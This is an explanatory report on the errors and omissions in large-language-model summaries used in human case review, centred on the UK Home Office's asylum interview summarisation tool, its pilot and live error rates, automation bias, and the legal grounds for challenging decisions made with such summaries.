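# Showing the Source Text beside AI Summaries in Human Case Review

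## What a summary can lose or change, and what the reviewer then sees

Public bodies and hospitals increasingly use large language models, programs that generate text from patterns learned in training, to summarize long files. An asylum caseworker may read a summary of an interview instead of the transcript, and a doctor may read a summary of a patient's record instead of the notes. Here, the source text is the original document, and the reviewer is the person who reads in order to decide or check a case. The usual safeguard is a human in the loop, meaning that a person makes the decision rather than the software. But a reviewer who sees only the summary cannot tell when it has left out or changed the fact that decides the case.

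A generated summary differs from two older aids, the extract and the index. An extract copies passages word for word. The selection can mislead, but every sentence is the witness's or doctor's own. An index lists only headings or page numbers, so the reader has to go back to the file. A language model writes new sentences, which can read fluently even when they drop a negation, a date or a degree of doubt. Some developers combine these methods. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* describes a system for patients with heart failure that first extracts a fixed set of facts from the record, then turns them into prose and links key details back to the documents.

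Even a program can do worse when it uses a summary as a replacement for the file rather than as an index to it. *Parthenon Law* (2026) tested AI agents on legal matters with and without a stored summary of each document. On average, the summaries did not improve performance. Performance fell most on tasks such as identifying, extracting and comparing facts, where the agents used the summaries as compressed source text and did not go back to the originals.

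Researchers call a generated statement a hallucination if the source contradicts it or does not support it. In *Traceable Text*, Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024) found that GPT-4's summaries of medical notes contained both contradictions and extrapolations that might well be true but that the note did not establish. Distortion is a broader term that also covers lost qualifications and changes in tone, which can mislead without inventing any event. *InFi-Check* (2026) gives an example of a lost qualification, in which a forecast that cinemas "should still reach" a box-office total becomes a report that they "reached" it.

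Summaries of conversations bring a further problem, because the model has to turn what people said into third-person narrative. Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL-SUMMER*, had annotators check 192 summaries of short chats for ten types of error. They found that 20.8% of the summaries contained "viewpoint distortion", which means presenting a speaker's claim as established fact. The researchers consider this acceptable when the stakes are low but a real fault when they are high, and the stakes in an asylum interview are clearly high.

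An omission is something in the source that matters to the decision and is missing from the summary. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) split this into two judgments for hospital records: whether a sentence belongs in the summary, and whether the summary covers its content. The first judgment depends on how the text will be used. Ramnath and colleagues faced this problem when they counted missing material. At least one whole turn of the conversation was missing from 29.7% of their summaries, but on a stricter count, which they call unrealistic, 73.4% lacked some detail.

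### An invented interview

The following example is invented. An asylum applicant tells an interviewer:

> I was held for three days in March. They did not beat me then. In June the same men came to my house and my brother was shot. I first said May because I was confused about the calendar.

A language model condenses the answer to this:

> He was detained for three days in March and beaten. His brother was killed in June.

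"Beaten" contradicts the applicant's denial. "Killed" is an unsupported addition, since a man who has been shot may survive. The summary also drops the word "then", which left open the possibility of a beating on some other occasion, something a careful interviewer would ask about. It changes "held" to "detained", which slightly alters the tone and hints at police or soldiers, although the applicant has not identified the men. Both sentences also present his claims as fact. The summary omits "the same men", the earlier answer "May" and the reason he gives for that answer.

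The lost link between the March detention and the June visit matters to the substance of the claim. Sweeney's *Credibility, Proof and Refugee Law* explains that an applicant in the UK must show a well-founded fear of persecution "to a reasonable degree of likelihood". The persecution must also be for one of the reasons listed in the 1951 Refugee Convention. Men who detain someone and come to his house three months later appear to be pursuing him, but without the link the reviewer sees two misfortunes that may be unrelated.

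The missing explanation of the date can affect whether the caseworker believes him. Applicants seldom have documents, so their claims depend heavily on their own accounts. Sweeney describes the usual test of an account as a check for internal consistency, consistency with known facts, and plausibility. Suppose that a form from the applicant's first meeting with officials dates the shooting to May. The caseworker finds June in the summary, with no reason for the change. According to openDemocracy's *Inconsistent story doesn't mean you're lying*, discrepancies between retellings are one of the two most common grounds for refusing a claim as not credible. A difference in dates can itself count against an applicant. In the case behind the Ninth Circuit's *Jarnail Singh, Petitioner, v. Alberto R. Gonzales* (2005), an immigration judge gave four grounds for disbelieving an applicant, and one was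 that the arrest dates in his testimony differed from those he had given an asylum officer.

Caseworkers have good reasons not to rely so heavily on dates. Evans Cameron's *Refugee Status Determination and the Limits of Memory* lists dates, duration, frequency and sequence among the things people commonly misremember. A complaint to a UN committee, in the Atlas of Torture collection, cites the UN refugee agency's position that an inability to recall all dates should not be decisive. But a caseworker can apply such advice only to an explanation she knows about. She might hear the applicant's explanation about the calendar and still not believe it, but she would then be judging the evidence. With only the summary, she can't judge his explanation, because as far as she knows he never gave one.

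Some of the errors could also help the applicant. "Beaten" and "killed" make his account more serious, and a caseworker could grant the claim partly because of them. But they could also hurt him later. If he tells a tribunal that nobody beat him in March, and someone there mistakes the summary for a record of his words, he will seem to have changed his story.

### Why models omit

One cause is the length limit. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) tested what is lost first by asking 13 models to summarize the same documents in 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words. When the documents were abstracts of clinical trials, even the 10-word summaries kept the topic of the study. The study's design and the statistical significance of its results appeared mainly in summaries of 100 words or more. The shorter summaries thus kept what a trial was about but mostly left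 out the details a reader would need to judge how far to trust it, and the explanation of a mistaken date is a similar kind of detail.

Newer models also lose facts when space is limited. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on keeping a running text memory of a user's history. The memory retained 63.2% of the facts under a cap of 2,048 tokens (word pieces), 83.1% under 4,096 and 90.8% under 8,192. Summaries of long transcripts can be far shorter. In *Segment-level Tree Search for Long Meeting Document Summarization* (2026), the unaided model summarized meeting transcripts of more than 10,000 tokens in less than 1% of their length, a ratio that would reduce a 10,000-token interview to a short paragraph. The reference summaries in the same dataset were even shorter, at 0.62% of the source length, so the compression partly reflects how people write summaries.

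A second cause is how the model selects for relevance. A prompt that asks for "key events and dates" can lead the model to keep June and drop the remark about May, which is neither an event nor, strictly, a date. If the prompt doesn't specify what is relevant, the model uses its own ranking. The 2025 study of salience found that this ranking agreed only weakly with the ratings of experts in each field, though the 13 models it tested all date from 2024 or earlier.

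Models can omit much of what a summary should contain even when told what to cover. Dou, Mamut and Xu (2026), in *Gavel*, gave 12 models the files of civil rights lawsuits and definitions of 26 items to include, such as the filing date, the parties and any settlement. On a score that gives partial credit, about 67% of what the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, supplied for those items matched summaries by legal experts, but it supplied only about 55% of what the experts had included. The models did well on common items but badly on rare ones. When Dou and colleagues had the documents processed piece by piece, with the items collected along the way, coverage was on average 28 percentage points higher than in the leading models' summaries. The models could therefore extract the information, and much of the loss occurred when they turned the whole file into prose in a single pass. All 12 models date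 from 2025, so the scores are probably out of date. For case review, the weakness on rare items is the main concern, because the fact that decides a case is often peculiar to it.

The last cause is position in a long input, for which the evidence is mixed. *Unstructured Evidence Attribution for Long Context Query Focused Summarization* (2025) asked models to cite evidence for their summaries and found that every base model neglected the middle of the source. Ramnath and colleagues saw the same tendency in chats of no more than twenty turns, where the missing turns came mostly from the middle. By contrast, *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer questions about single facts anywhere in an input close to the model's maximum length. These results are compatible because finding a requested fact is easier than choosing which of thousands of facts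 belong in a summary. The GPT-5.5 memories also still had a dip in the middle.

AI summaries seem to get worse as the source gets longer, regardless of where in the source the information appears. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) compared human and model summaries of scientific papers, dividing the papers into thirds by length. The human summaries' lead in informativeness grew from 0.18 in the shortest third to 0.54 in the longest, and their lead in faithfulness to the source grew from 0.26 to 0.57.

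People also omit things. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians' summaries of simulated primary care records lacked important information more often than GPT-4's did. But a clinician who writes a summary has read the record first (the median reading time was a little over seven minutes) and may remember what she left out, while someone reviewing a generated summary may never have seen the omitted information.

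### Three arrangements on the screen

The simplest arrangement shows the reviewer only the summary. The source may be in another system or tab, but opening it takes extra time, and the caseworker in the invented case, who has two smooth sentences to read, has no particular reason to open it.

A side-by-side display shows the summary and the source text together on the screen. The reviewer can then find every error in the example if they read the source. Reading four sentences is easy, but reading the transcript of a long interview is the work that the summary was supposed to save. A reviewer in a hurry may glance at the source only when something in the summary looks odd.

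A linked summary adds provenance links from statements in the summary to the source passages said to support them. In the design by Kambhamettu and colleagues, the two texts appear side by side, and moving the pointer over a phrase in the summary highlights the matching source passage. In the invented case, a reader who points to "beaten" would see "They did not beat me then" highlighted. No link leads to the sentence about May, because no phrase in the summary corresponds to it. Backlinks, which run from source to summary, partly remedy this. By holding down a key, the reader can highlight every source passage that has a counterpart in the summary. The text left unhighlighted may include an important omission, but much of it will be detail that nobody needs.

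The linked text may not support the summary. Kambhamettu and colleagues generate the links with further prompts after the summary is written, so the links are also model output and can be wrong. For collections of documents, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification*, also label each claim by whether the evidence supports it, contradicts it or is insufficient.

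### Automation bias and the missing cue

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what the machine did not flag. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence of both from aviation and monitoring work, and notes that the size of the effect seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act names the bias and requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able "to remain aware" of it (quoted in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, 2025). Awareness may not be enough, however, since *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* concludes from the medical literature that various measures reduce the bias but none reliably removes it. It also concludes that heavy workload, complex tasks and lack of time make the bias more likely. These conditions are ordinary in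 an asylum office or an emergency department.

That literature uses "omission" differently, to mean a person's failure to act because no prompt came. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* measured such failures with software that alerts prescribers to dangerous prescriptions. Correct alerts reduced prescribing errors by 58.8%, which is a good reason to rely on them. But when the software wrongly gave no alert, participants missed 28.7% more errors than they did with no software at all, apparently because they took the lack of an alert to mean the prescription was safe. An alert system is much simpler than a summary, so the figure does not apply to summaries. The mechanism plausibly does, since a reviewer could take a summary that doesn't mention a corrected date to mean that no date was corrected.

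Omissions are harder for a reviewer to notice than contradictions because there is no wrong word on the screen to doubt. Every sentence of a summary can be accurate while a decisive qualification is missing. In *COVERAGE-TRACE*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) show that omissions are hard to detect even with software. They built 80 pairs of meeting summaries that differed in whether they contained one chosen fact, and scored detection methods on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect separation. The best method that used only the text scored 0.640. Their own method changes the fact in the source, for instance from "three quarters" to "two thirds", and measures how much less probable the summary becomes to a language model. It scored between 0.764 and 0.825, though a simpler version fell to about 0.6 after they allowed for rewordings that keep the meaning the same. The test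 also specified which fact to look for, and a caseworker would not have that information.

In the invented case, the only sign that something is wrong is the "May" on the earlier form. A caseworker who has only the summary will most likely read it as a sign about the applicant.

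## Asylum interview summaries at the UK Home Office

The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, decides asylum claims. Since April 2026 its caseworkers have had AI-written summaries of the interviews in which applicants explain why they fled. An interview transcript can run to 50 pages or more, and the Asylum Case Summarisation tool (ACS) condenses it into a short document. A second tool, Asylum Policy Search (APS), finds and summarizes the department's notes on conditions in the applicant's country. Both run on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* by Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights. The group wants the Home Office to suspend both tools. A legal opinion it commissioned concluded that they are likely to be unlawful.

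The Home Office piloted the tools in 2024 and published the results in April 2025. Most public evidence about ACS in live use comes from ministers' answers to Parliament and freedom of information requests.

### The 2024 pilot

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers two eight-week trials of ACS in the same two decision-making units, one in May and June 2024 and the other in September and October. In the first trial, 60 caseworkers had summaries and 15 did not. In the second, 45 had them and 15 did not. Across both trials, caseworkers logged 334 cases with summaries and 95 without, only about three per person per trial in each group. The department chose the two units because they were available, and it does not report assigning caseworkers to the groups at random.

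Caseworkers with summaries spent an average of 23 minutes (32%) less reviewing each transcript, which implies about 49 minutes per transcript with a summary and about 72 without. Caseworkers logged these times themselves. In interviews and survey replies, they described the summary as a refresher that oriented them to the basis of the claim.

Some caseworkers saved little time because the summaries gave no references to the interview transcript. To read the applicant's own account of an arrest mentioned in the summary, for example, a caseworker had to search the transcript. The designers left references out to reduce technical complexity during the pilot, and the Home Office said it could revisit that choice.

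After the first trial, 26 of 60 people replied to the survey. Of these, 20 (77%) said the summary helped them to understand the case quickly and 17 (65%) wanted to go on using the tool. Only 11 (42%) felt it gave them the right amount of information, and six (23%) were not fully confident in the information it gave. The published results do not show whether the other 15 wanted more information, wanted less or had no view. Only six people answered the survey after the second trial, and the Home Office left their answers out.

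Technical specialists reviewed each summary for accuracy before any caseworker saw it. They judged 9% to be inaccurate or missing information and removed them from the pilot. Caseworkers handled those cases in the usual way. The Home Office doesn't break the 9% down into errors and omissions or give an example of either.

The removals may have inflated the time saving. Summaries tend to get worse as the source gets longer, so the removed cases may have had the longest transcripts, while the comparison group kept its long ones. If the removed cases would have taken twice the average time to review, removing 9% of cases would lower a 72-minute average to about 65 minutes, even if the summaries saved no time. That would account for 7 of the 23 minutes saved. This assumption may be wrong, and the published figures are not enough to check it. The 23-minute figure also excludes the time the specialists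 spent on their review.

### The finding on decision quality

The Home Office then checked whether the summaries had affected decisions by assessing a sample from each group with Calibre, its quality assurance system. The proportion of decisions judged sound was similar in both groups, and none of the reasons for marking a decision down concerned the tool. The Home Office took this to suggest that ACS had neither improved nor harmed decisions.

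The finding is weak, mainly because of the specialists' review. The caseworker is supposed to be the safeguard, but in the pilot specialists checked the summaries for errors first. If the specialist was paying attention, a summary that said "beaten" where the applicant had said "They did not beat me then" would never have reached a caseworker. The pilot therefore shows how caseworkers decide with summaries that a colleague has already approved, but not whether they would have caught the faulty 9%, which they never saw. The specialists probably missed a few other faulty summaries, but nobody has published how many or how caseworkers dealt with them.

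The quality measure could also have missed a sizeable difference. In *An inspection of asylum casework*, Tuckett (2026), the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, reports results from the same system. In the year to March 2025, which includes both ACS trials, 51% of routinely sampled decisions were satisfactory. If about half of decisions pass, even a check of every logged case in the pilot could not reliably have told a difference of less than about 11 percentage points from chance. The Home Office does not give the size of its sample, and a smaller sample would miss larger differences.

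It is also uncertain whether the assessors applied Calibre's standards consistently. Senior caseworkers are supposed to check the technical specialists' assessments, but in some units they did not. Where they did, they found only 28% of the assessments of decisions in the year to March 2025 satisfactory. For the year to October 2025, Tuckett's inspectors calculated from Calibre data that 54% of decisions were satisfactory, while the Home Office arrived at 62%, and they could not reconcile the figures.

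After the second trial, the Home Office held 11 interviews to find out whether caseworkers were relying on the tool too much. No interviewee felt that the summary had influenced their decisions or could do so. But a caseworker who had unknowingly been misled by an omission would give the same answer. Caseworkers also logged only about three cases each, so few had time to develop a habit of trusting the tool.

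Outsiders cannot easily fill these gaps. The Home Office refused a request for more information about the evaluation, and in June 2026 the Information Commissioner, who rules on such refusals, decided that the department was entitled to withhold the information (ICO, *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026).

### APS, a tool with references

APS gives references with its answers, which ACS did not do in the pilot, and caseworkers have to open the full policy note before relying on an answer. The Home Office tested APS from October to December 2024 in two other units, with 50 caseworkers using it and 30 working without it. The users saved an average of 37 minutes per case, about 12 before the interview and 25 while writing the decision. They reported that the tool had provided enough information and references for 82% of their queries.

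The references did not obviously make caseworkers trust the tool more. In the APS survey, 79% of the 39 respondents said they were confident that its answers represented the policy note accurately, which leaves 21% who did not say so. That is close to the 23% who were not fully confident in ACS, and both surveys were small. Open Rights Group compares that 23% with the 5% who were not confident in the accuracy of APS, but the two percentages count different things. The better argument for references is that they let a doubtful caseworker check quickly. With APS she can open the note, whereas in the ACS pilot she had to search the transcript for the passage or leave the doubt unresolved.

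Mistakes in summaries of policy notes are also easier to catch than mistakes in summaries of interviews. Many caseworkers consult the same note, so there are many chances for someone who knows it to notice an error in the summary. But perhaps only one or two officials will ever read a given interview transcript closely.

APS was available in every unit by July 2025. Tuckett gives it one paragraph, in which he describes the use of AI in asylum casework as "in its infancy" and reports that the tool's effectiveness and reliability "were varied", without giving examples of what went wrong. In his survey that July, 95 of 252 caseworkers had used APS. When asked whether the AI tools they had used gave accurate and relevant information, 72 agreed, 21 disagreed and 45 took neither side. However, the question covered every AI tool a caseworker had tried, and 38 people had used something other than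 the two official ones.

Inspectors found evidence that caseworkers had used Copilot and ChatGPT inappropriately in interviews and decision letters, although the department does not permit Copilot for either purpose. Managers told the inspectors they had dealt with these instances.

The inspection contains almost no information about ACS. The inspectors finished their work in December 2025, four months before the tool went live, and only six of the 252 caseworkers had used it.

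### How people retold the pilot

People who condensed the Home Office's results made some of the same errors that language models make. In the clearest example, the evaluation found that 42% of caseworkers felt the summary gave them the right amount of information. *AI will help make 'life-or-death' calls in rammed UK asylum system*, a Context news report from the following month, instead said that "less than half" of caseworkers reported that the tool "gave them the correct information". This changed aFinding about quantity into one about accuracy. Anyone who read only the news report would think that most caseworkers had received wrong information from the tool, which the evaluation did not find.

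The same report put the share of inaccurate summaries at about 9%, but the Home Office's figure covered summaries that were inaccurate "or had missing information". Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2025), another press account from that May, included both categories.

The Home Office also dropped a qualification within its own document. The opening summary states that the tools "did not appear to impact negatively or positively on decision quality" during piloting. The conclusion omits "appear" and "during piloting", stating, "The tool did not impact on decision quality." This version is easier to quote, but it claims far more than the pilot could establish.

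Anyone who doubts one of these versions can check it against the evaluation in a few minutes, because the evaluation is short and public. To check an ACS summary, a caseworker has to go through a transcript of up to 50 pages, and almost nobody else can do it for her.

### The live tool

The Home Office had planned to have ACS fully in use by January 2026, according to Computing's *Home Office AI tool for asylum decisions under fire*. It went live on 27 April. A week earlier, Alex Norris, then the minister for border security and asylum, answered an MP's question about error rates by repeating the pilot's figures of 9% and 23% (Norris, 2026, *Asylum*).

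Another question was what the department was doing to ensure that caseworkers did not receive inaccurate or incomplete summaries. Norris replied on 28 April that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim, and that routine quality checks cover whether they have considered all the documents. The department was still setting out its arrangements for evaluating ACS and collecting feedback. He did not mention anyone checking a summary before a caseworker reads it. A specialist had approved every summary in the pilot, but that protection appears to have ended with it.

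Specialists check some of the live summaries. The fullest account of the results is Illingworth's *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (2026), which draws on a freedom of information response. After the rollout, specialists checked 203 summaries, of which 139 passed and 45 (22%) failed. That failure rate is more than double the pilot's.

The passes and failures add up to 184, which leaves 19 summaries unaccounted for. Illingworth reports that a summary goes to a second review if it fails or if someone flags it, and that 56 summaries did. If those 56 include all 45 failures, the other 11 were presumably flagged summaries from among the 19, which leaves eight unexplained. Those eight may have been waiting for a decision when the Home Office replied.

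At the second review, 30 of the 56 summaries failed. If the other 26 passed, the final failure rate among the 203 is about 15%, and the widely repeated 22% may be only the first reader's verdict. The second reader would also have overturned at least 15 of the 45 original failures. Specialists with the transcript in front of them evidently disagree quite often about whether a summary is good enough.

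The 22% and the 9% come from checks that differ in several ways:

| | Pilot (2024) | Live tool (from April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries checked | All | 203, with no published method of selection |
| Reasons to fail a summary | Inaccurate, or missing information | Not useful for orientation, or a low score for consistency |
| Share that failed | 9% | 22%, or about 15% after second review |
| Caseworkers using the tool | Two units | All units |
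| Check before the caseworker reads it | Yes | None announced |

Open Rights Group points out that the raw error rate is higher for the live tool than it was in the pilot, but the tool may not have become worse. A specialist can now fail an accurate and complete summary because it would not help a caseworker orient herself, which was not a stated reason for removal in the pilot. The live tool is also used on interviews from every unit in the country. However, the new rule is more lenient about omissions.

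One of the marking form's five criteria, relevance, covers whether the summary has left out the most important facts from the interview. Illingworth points out that a low relevance score does not fail a summary. Under the Home Office rule he quotes, a summary fails only if the specialist finds it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or gives it 2 or less for factual consistency. The rule as quoted supports his reading. A specialist who notices that the central event is missing would probably call the summary useless, and it would fail. But smaller omissions can still matter. A summary that leaves out the invented applicant's remark about May still orients the caseworker and contradicts nothing in the transcript, so it could lose marks for relevance and pass.

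Some summaries that passed may therefore lack something important, and the 22% doesn't include them. The Home Office presumably has the relevance scores, since specialists fill in the form for every summary they check. Publishing those scores would give the first direct evidence of how often ACS leaves out important facts.

### How far the spot checks can be trusted

Nobody has published how the specialists chose the 203 summaries. Open Rights Group refers to "dip sampling", which means checking a few cases out of many, not necessarily at random. If the choice was random, the true failure rate at first review probably lies between about 16% and 28%. If specialists looked mainly at cases that caseworkers had complained about, the observed rate would be too high, but not by much, because caseworkers sent in only seven reports about the tool in four months. Even if all seven were among the 45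 failures, removing them would leave 38 failures out of 196, or 19%. Specialists might also have favored long interviews or particular units, and the effect of that can't be estimated.

Open Rights Group states that specialists checked "0.3% of total generated summaries" between April and July. Illingworth arrives at the same share but notes that the Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced. He estimates roughly 70,000 by multiplying Open Rights Group's average of 17,515 cases a month by four, and says the calculation is his own.

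The estimate is probably too low. ACS went live on 27 April, about three months before the end of July, and using that shorter period would by itself raise the share to about 0.4%. Also, 70,000 is more than the total number of people waiting for a first decision in November 2025, which Tuckett puts below 50,000. Even with new applicants joining the queue, it seems unlikely that the department interviewed that many people and summarized their interviews in so short a period. The monthly figure may count every case that staff worked on, with or without a new interview. If the tool produced 20,000 summaries, the specialists checked 1% of them.

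A random sample of 203 gives nearly the same precision whether it comes from 20,000 summaries or 70,000, so the exact share checked matters less than it seems to. But at either 0.3% or 1%, almost every faulty summary reaches a caseworker without a specialist having looked at it, so the checks can't protect individual applicants.

Open Rights Group also claims that there is "no quality assurance" for the summaries, although the same list of findings mentions the specialists' checks. The claim makes more sense if it refers to the routine monthly check on caseworkers' decisions. According to Illingworth, ministers confirmed in letters that this check covers whether the caseworker read all the evidence and does not cover the summary. An assessor could therefore approve a decision without opening the summary the caseworker used.

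### Whether the caseworker still reads the transcript

The Home Office argues that none of this should affect a decision. A spokesperson told WIRED in October 2026 that trained caseworkers decide every claim and that the tools only "assist in navigating interview records and policy information". Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) includes the full statement. Norris's answers make essentially the same argument, that the summary orients the caseworker, who reads the evidence herself.

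The defence is a good one if caseworkers do read the whole transcript, because they will then have read whatever the summary left out and may notice the gap. Illingworth doubts that they do. He argues that the 23 minutes in the pilot were minutes spent reviewing transcripts, so the tool saves time only to the extent that caseworkers read the summary instead of the transcript.

The saving could also come from less rereading. A caseworker may read the full transcript, put the case aside, and return days later to write the decision. A summary lets her skip part of the rereading she would otherwise do, and she has still read every word once. The Home Office's account fits this explanation. It says ACS is meant to speed up "(re)familiarisation", and caseworkers called the summary a refresher. In Tuckett's survey, 73% of caseworkers said their unit always or often used an "interview-decide" model,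 in which, as the name suggests, the person who makes the decision also conducted the interview and so has already heard the applicant's account.

The times in the pilot fit either account. If a typical transcript is 50 pages, 72 minutes allows a little under a minute and a half per page, enough for little more than one careful reading. Cutting that to 49 minutes would mean that caseworkers were skimming on their only reading. If a typical transcript is 25 pages, 72 minutes allows nearly three minutes per page, and the time saved could have come from rereading. The Home Office has published only the upper end of the range of transcript lengths. Records of when caseworkers opened each transcript, and for how long, would show which account is right. The department already logs every question that caseworkers put to APS, as Norris told Parliament, so a similar record for ACS should be possible.

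Some caseworkers in the pilot complained that the missing references slowed them down. This counts in the Home Office's favor, because they must have been going back to the transcript to look for passages, so at least some caseworkers were using the summary as an index.

But rereading is useful even to a caseworker who heard the interview, because she can check a detail before relying on it in the decision. Suppose she interviewed the man in the invented example three weeks ago and has done a dozen interviews since. If she relies on the summary, she may write that he gave inconsistent dates, having forgotten that he explained the difference. A caseworker who takes over a file from a colleague has no memory of the interview at all. That must happen fairly often, since 882 caseworkers left in the thirteen months to May 2025, typically after about 11 months in the job.

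Alsherif and Deen (2026) report in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a briefing from Open Rights Group and SOAS University of London, that caseworkers do not have to check the tools' output against the original material. This is compatible with Norris's answer, because a caseworker can read all 50 pages of a transcript on Monday and the summary on Thursday, and satisfy the rule without comparing them.

Caseworkers also have strong reasons to hurry. In the inspector's survey, 84% of them said that senior managers put quantity first, and 2% said quality. The department raised its productivity targets in July 2025, when none of the main units was meeting its quality target. In the same period, it cut the share of decisions it routinely checks from 3.5% to 2%. Inspectors who examined case files found that caseworkers failed to explore important facts in interviews, and recorded and assessed relevant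 facts poorly when reaching decisions. These failings predate ACS, so the summaries did not cause them, but they do suggest that caseworkers who are short of time and rarely checked won't always read carefully, even when told to read everything.

The seven reports caseworkers made in four months are the closest thing to evidence of what they notice in live use. If the tool produced 5,000 summaries in that time, which is a cautious assumption, about 1,100 would have been faulty at the specialists' failure rate of 22%, and about 750 at 15%. Illingworth observes that voluntary channels always under-report, and he is surely right that the number of reports reflects how caseworkers use the inbox more than how good the summaries are. A busy caseworker who spots a mistake may just use the transcript and move on. Even so, one would expect more than seven reports if caseworkers were routinely comparing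 summaries with transcripts.

The applicant is best placed to spot an omission because he knows what he said. He can correct the record of his interview, but he never sees the summary.

### An inspection and an evaluation still to come

ACS may get its first outside examination in 2027. According to Bot Mutiny's account of an October 2026 WIRED report, the borders inspector has asked Open Rights Group for more information about the tools while drawing up next year's topics. The inspector's office would not confirm which topics it is considering, but said it knew of concerns about AI tools and pointed to its earlier finding of varied effectiveness and reliability, which was about APS. The office has not yet examined ACS in use.

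The Home Office's own follow-up is also still pending. Its pilot evaluation recommended a full evaluation after deployment, and in April 2026 Norris told Parliament that the department's analysts planned further work "in due course". In late October, when ACS had been in use for six months, a Home Office spokesperson said it had "already committed to publishing updated evaluations", which implies it had not yet published them.

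It is also unclear whether the live summaries include references to the transcript. The pilot evaluation recommended that the department address the tools' known limitations before a full rollout, and the one caseworkers had complained about was the lack of references. Illingworth writes that a caseworker who suspected an error could not trace it, but he relies on the pilot evaluation, and the designers may have added references since. In April 2026, Norris described the tool's output only as "a concise summary document".

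## The law on decisions made with the help of a summary

The UK has no statute written for AI, so anyone challenging a decision made with an ACS summary has to rely on general duties of fairness, data protection and equality. The fullest attempt to apply these duties is *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, a joint opinion by the barristers Robin Allen KC, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson, dated 22 February 2026. Open Rights Group commissioned the opinion and published it in March, according to *Legal opinion argues Home Office's use of AI in determining asylum claims*, a report by EIN, an immigration law information service.

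The opinion is lawyers' advice to a client that campaigns against the tools, not a court judgment, and nobody argued the Home Office's side. No court appears to have ruled on either tool since. Open Rights Group mentioned no ruling in the findings it published in October 2026, and it would surely have cited a favorable one.

People have also repeated the opinion's conclusion with different degrees of certainty. The barristers' chambers chose cautious titles, Cloisters Chambers' *Home Office use of AI in asylum decisions may be unlawful* and Doughty Street Chambers' *Home Office use of AI in asylum decision-making at significant risk*. The client, Open Rights Group, titled its press release *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases likely to be unlawful*, and Alsherif and Deen later wrote that the tools themselves are "likely unlawful". The opinion applies that phrase to one finding, that the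 Home Office does not tell applicants it is using AI. Most of the other findings depend on how caseworkers use the summaries.

### The argument and the Home Office's answers

The barristers' argument in Open Rights Group's legal opinion starts from the fact that ACS writes new text instead of indexing the transcript. They say a tool that listed the paragraphs where an applicant describes torture "might be invaluable", and they would have had far less to object to in it. The Home Office has not really contested that ACS writes new text, since ministers themselves call the output a summary. The barristers assume that APS, like ACS, gives no source references, but it does, so their argument is weaker for that tool.

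The new text matters legally only if it affects the decision. Like Illingworth, the barristers infer from the time saved that it does. The Home Office answers that caseworkers must read the transcript and that the tools "cannot be used in isolation", as Bot Mutiny reports. The barristers say they could find no clear guidance requiring this, but they also quote a freedom of information reply in which the department refers to "the requirement for the full interview transcript to be reviewed". The rule therefore seems to exist, and their better complaint is that nobody has described any way of enforcing it. They accept that "no issue would arise" if a caseworker used the summary as an aid and properly considered all of the source. This part of their case therefore depends on what caseworkers actually read, which the department has not shown.

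The two sides agree that applicants are not told about ACS. In the same reply, the Home Office said it would not tell them because the tool is an additional aid and does not replace the transcript. In October 2026, Open Rights Group reported that applicants were still not being told. Applicants can obtain the transcript and audio of the interview, so the department could argue that they already have the chance to correct the evidence that counts.

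But a correct transcript does not help an applicant whose caseworker relies on the summary, because the mistake is in a document the applicant has never seen. A refusal letter might reveal a false statement, such as a claim that someone beat him in March, but it is less likely to reveal an omission. The man in the invented interview would learn that the caseworker thought his dates were inconsistent, but not that the summary had left out his explanation.

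The barristers conclude that applicants have a common law right to know that the department is using AI and how, and to receive the summary. No court has yet recognized that right for AI summaries. The barristers derive it from cases on disclosure, including *Eisai* (2008), in which the Court of Appeal held that the body assessing medicines for the NHS had acted unfairly by withholding a working version of its economic model from a drug company. The company could not test the calculations without that version, much as applicants cannot check a summary they have not seen. But the model was central to the body's decision, and the Home Office denies that its summaries are central to its own decisions.

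Open Rights Group's opinion accepts some uses of summaries. The barristers think one could help a judge prepare for a hearing in a case with years of marginally relevant correspondence, because the parties will be at the hearing to correct her. An asylum applicant has no similar chance to correct mistakes before the Home Office decides.

### What a court could find wrong

If a caseworker relies on a summary that omits something important, the applicant's strongest complaint is that she did not consider his evidence. Decision-makers must consider everything material. In asylum cases, the courts expect the reasons for a decision to show that the caseworker properly considered every factor in the applicant's favor. The barristers add that it is not enough for the software to have taken a fact into account.

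The standard of proof also makes small losses more serious. Under the Nationality and Borders Act 2022, the applicant must show on the balance of probabilities that he has a characteristic that could lead to persecution, such as his religion or political opinion, and that he in fact fears persecution because of it. The lower test of reasonable likelihood now covers only what would happen to him on return. An unexplained change of date could therefore be enough to make him fail the higher test.

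He could also argue that the decision rests on a mistake of fact. The Court of Appeal set out the test in 2004 in *E v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, an asylum case. The test requires a mistake about an existing fact, which can include a mistake about what evidence is available. The true position must be uncontentious and objectively verifiable, the applicant must not be to blame for the mistake, and the mistake must have played a material part in the reasoning. Errors in a summary fit this test well because the transcript shows what the applicant said. A caseworker who believes the applicant never explained the word "May" is mistaken about the evidence. If her letter refuses the claim partly for that reason, he may be able to prove the mistake without seeing the summary.

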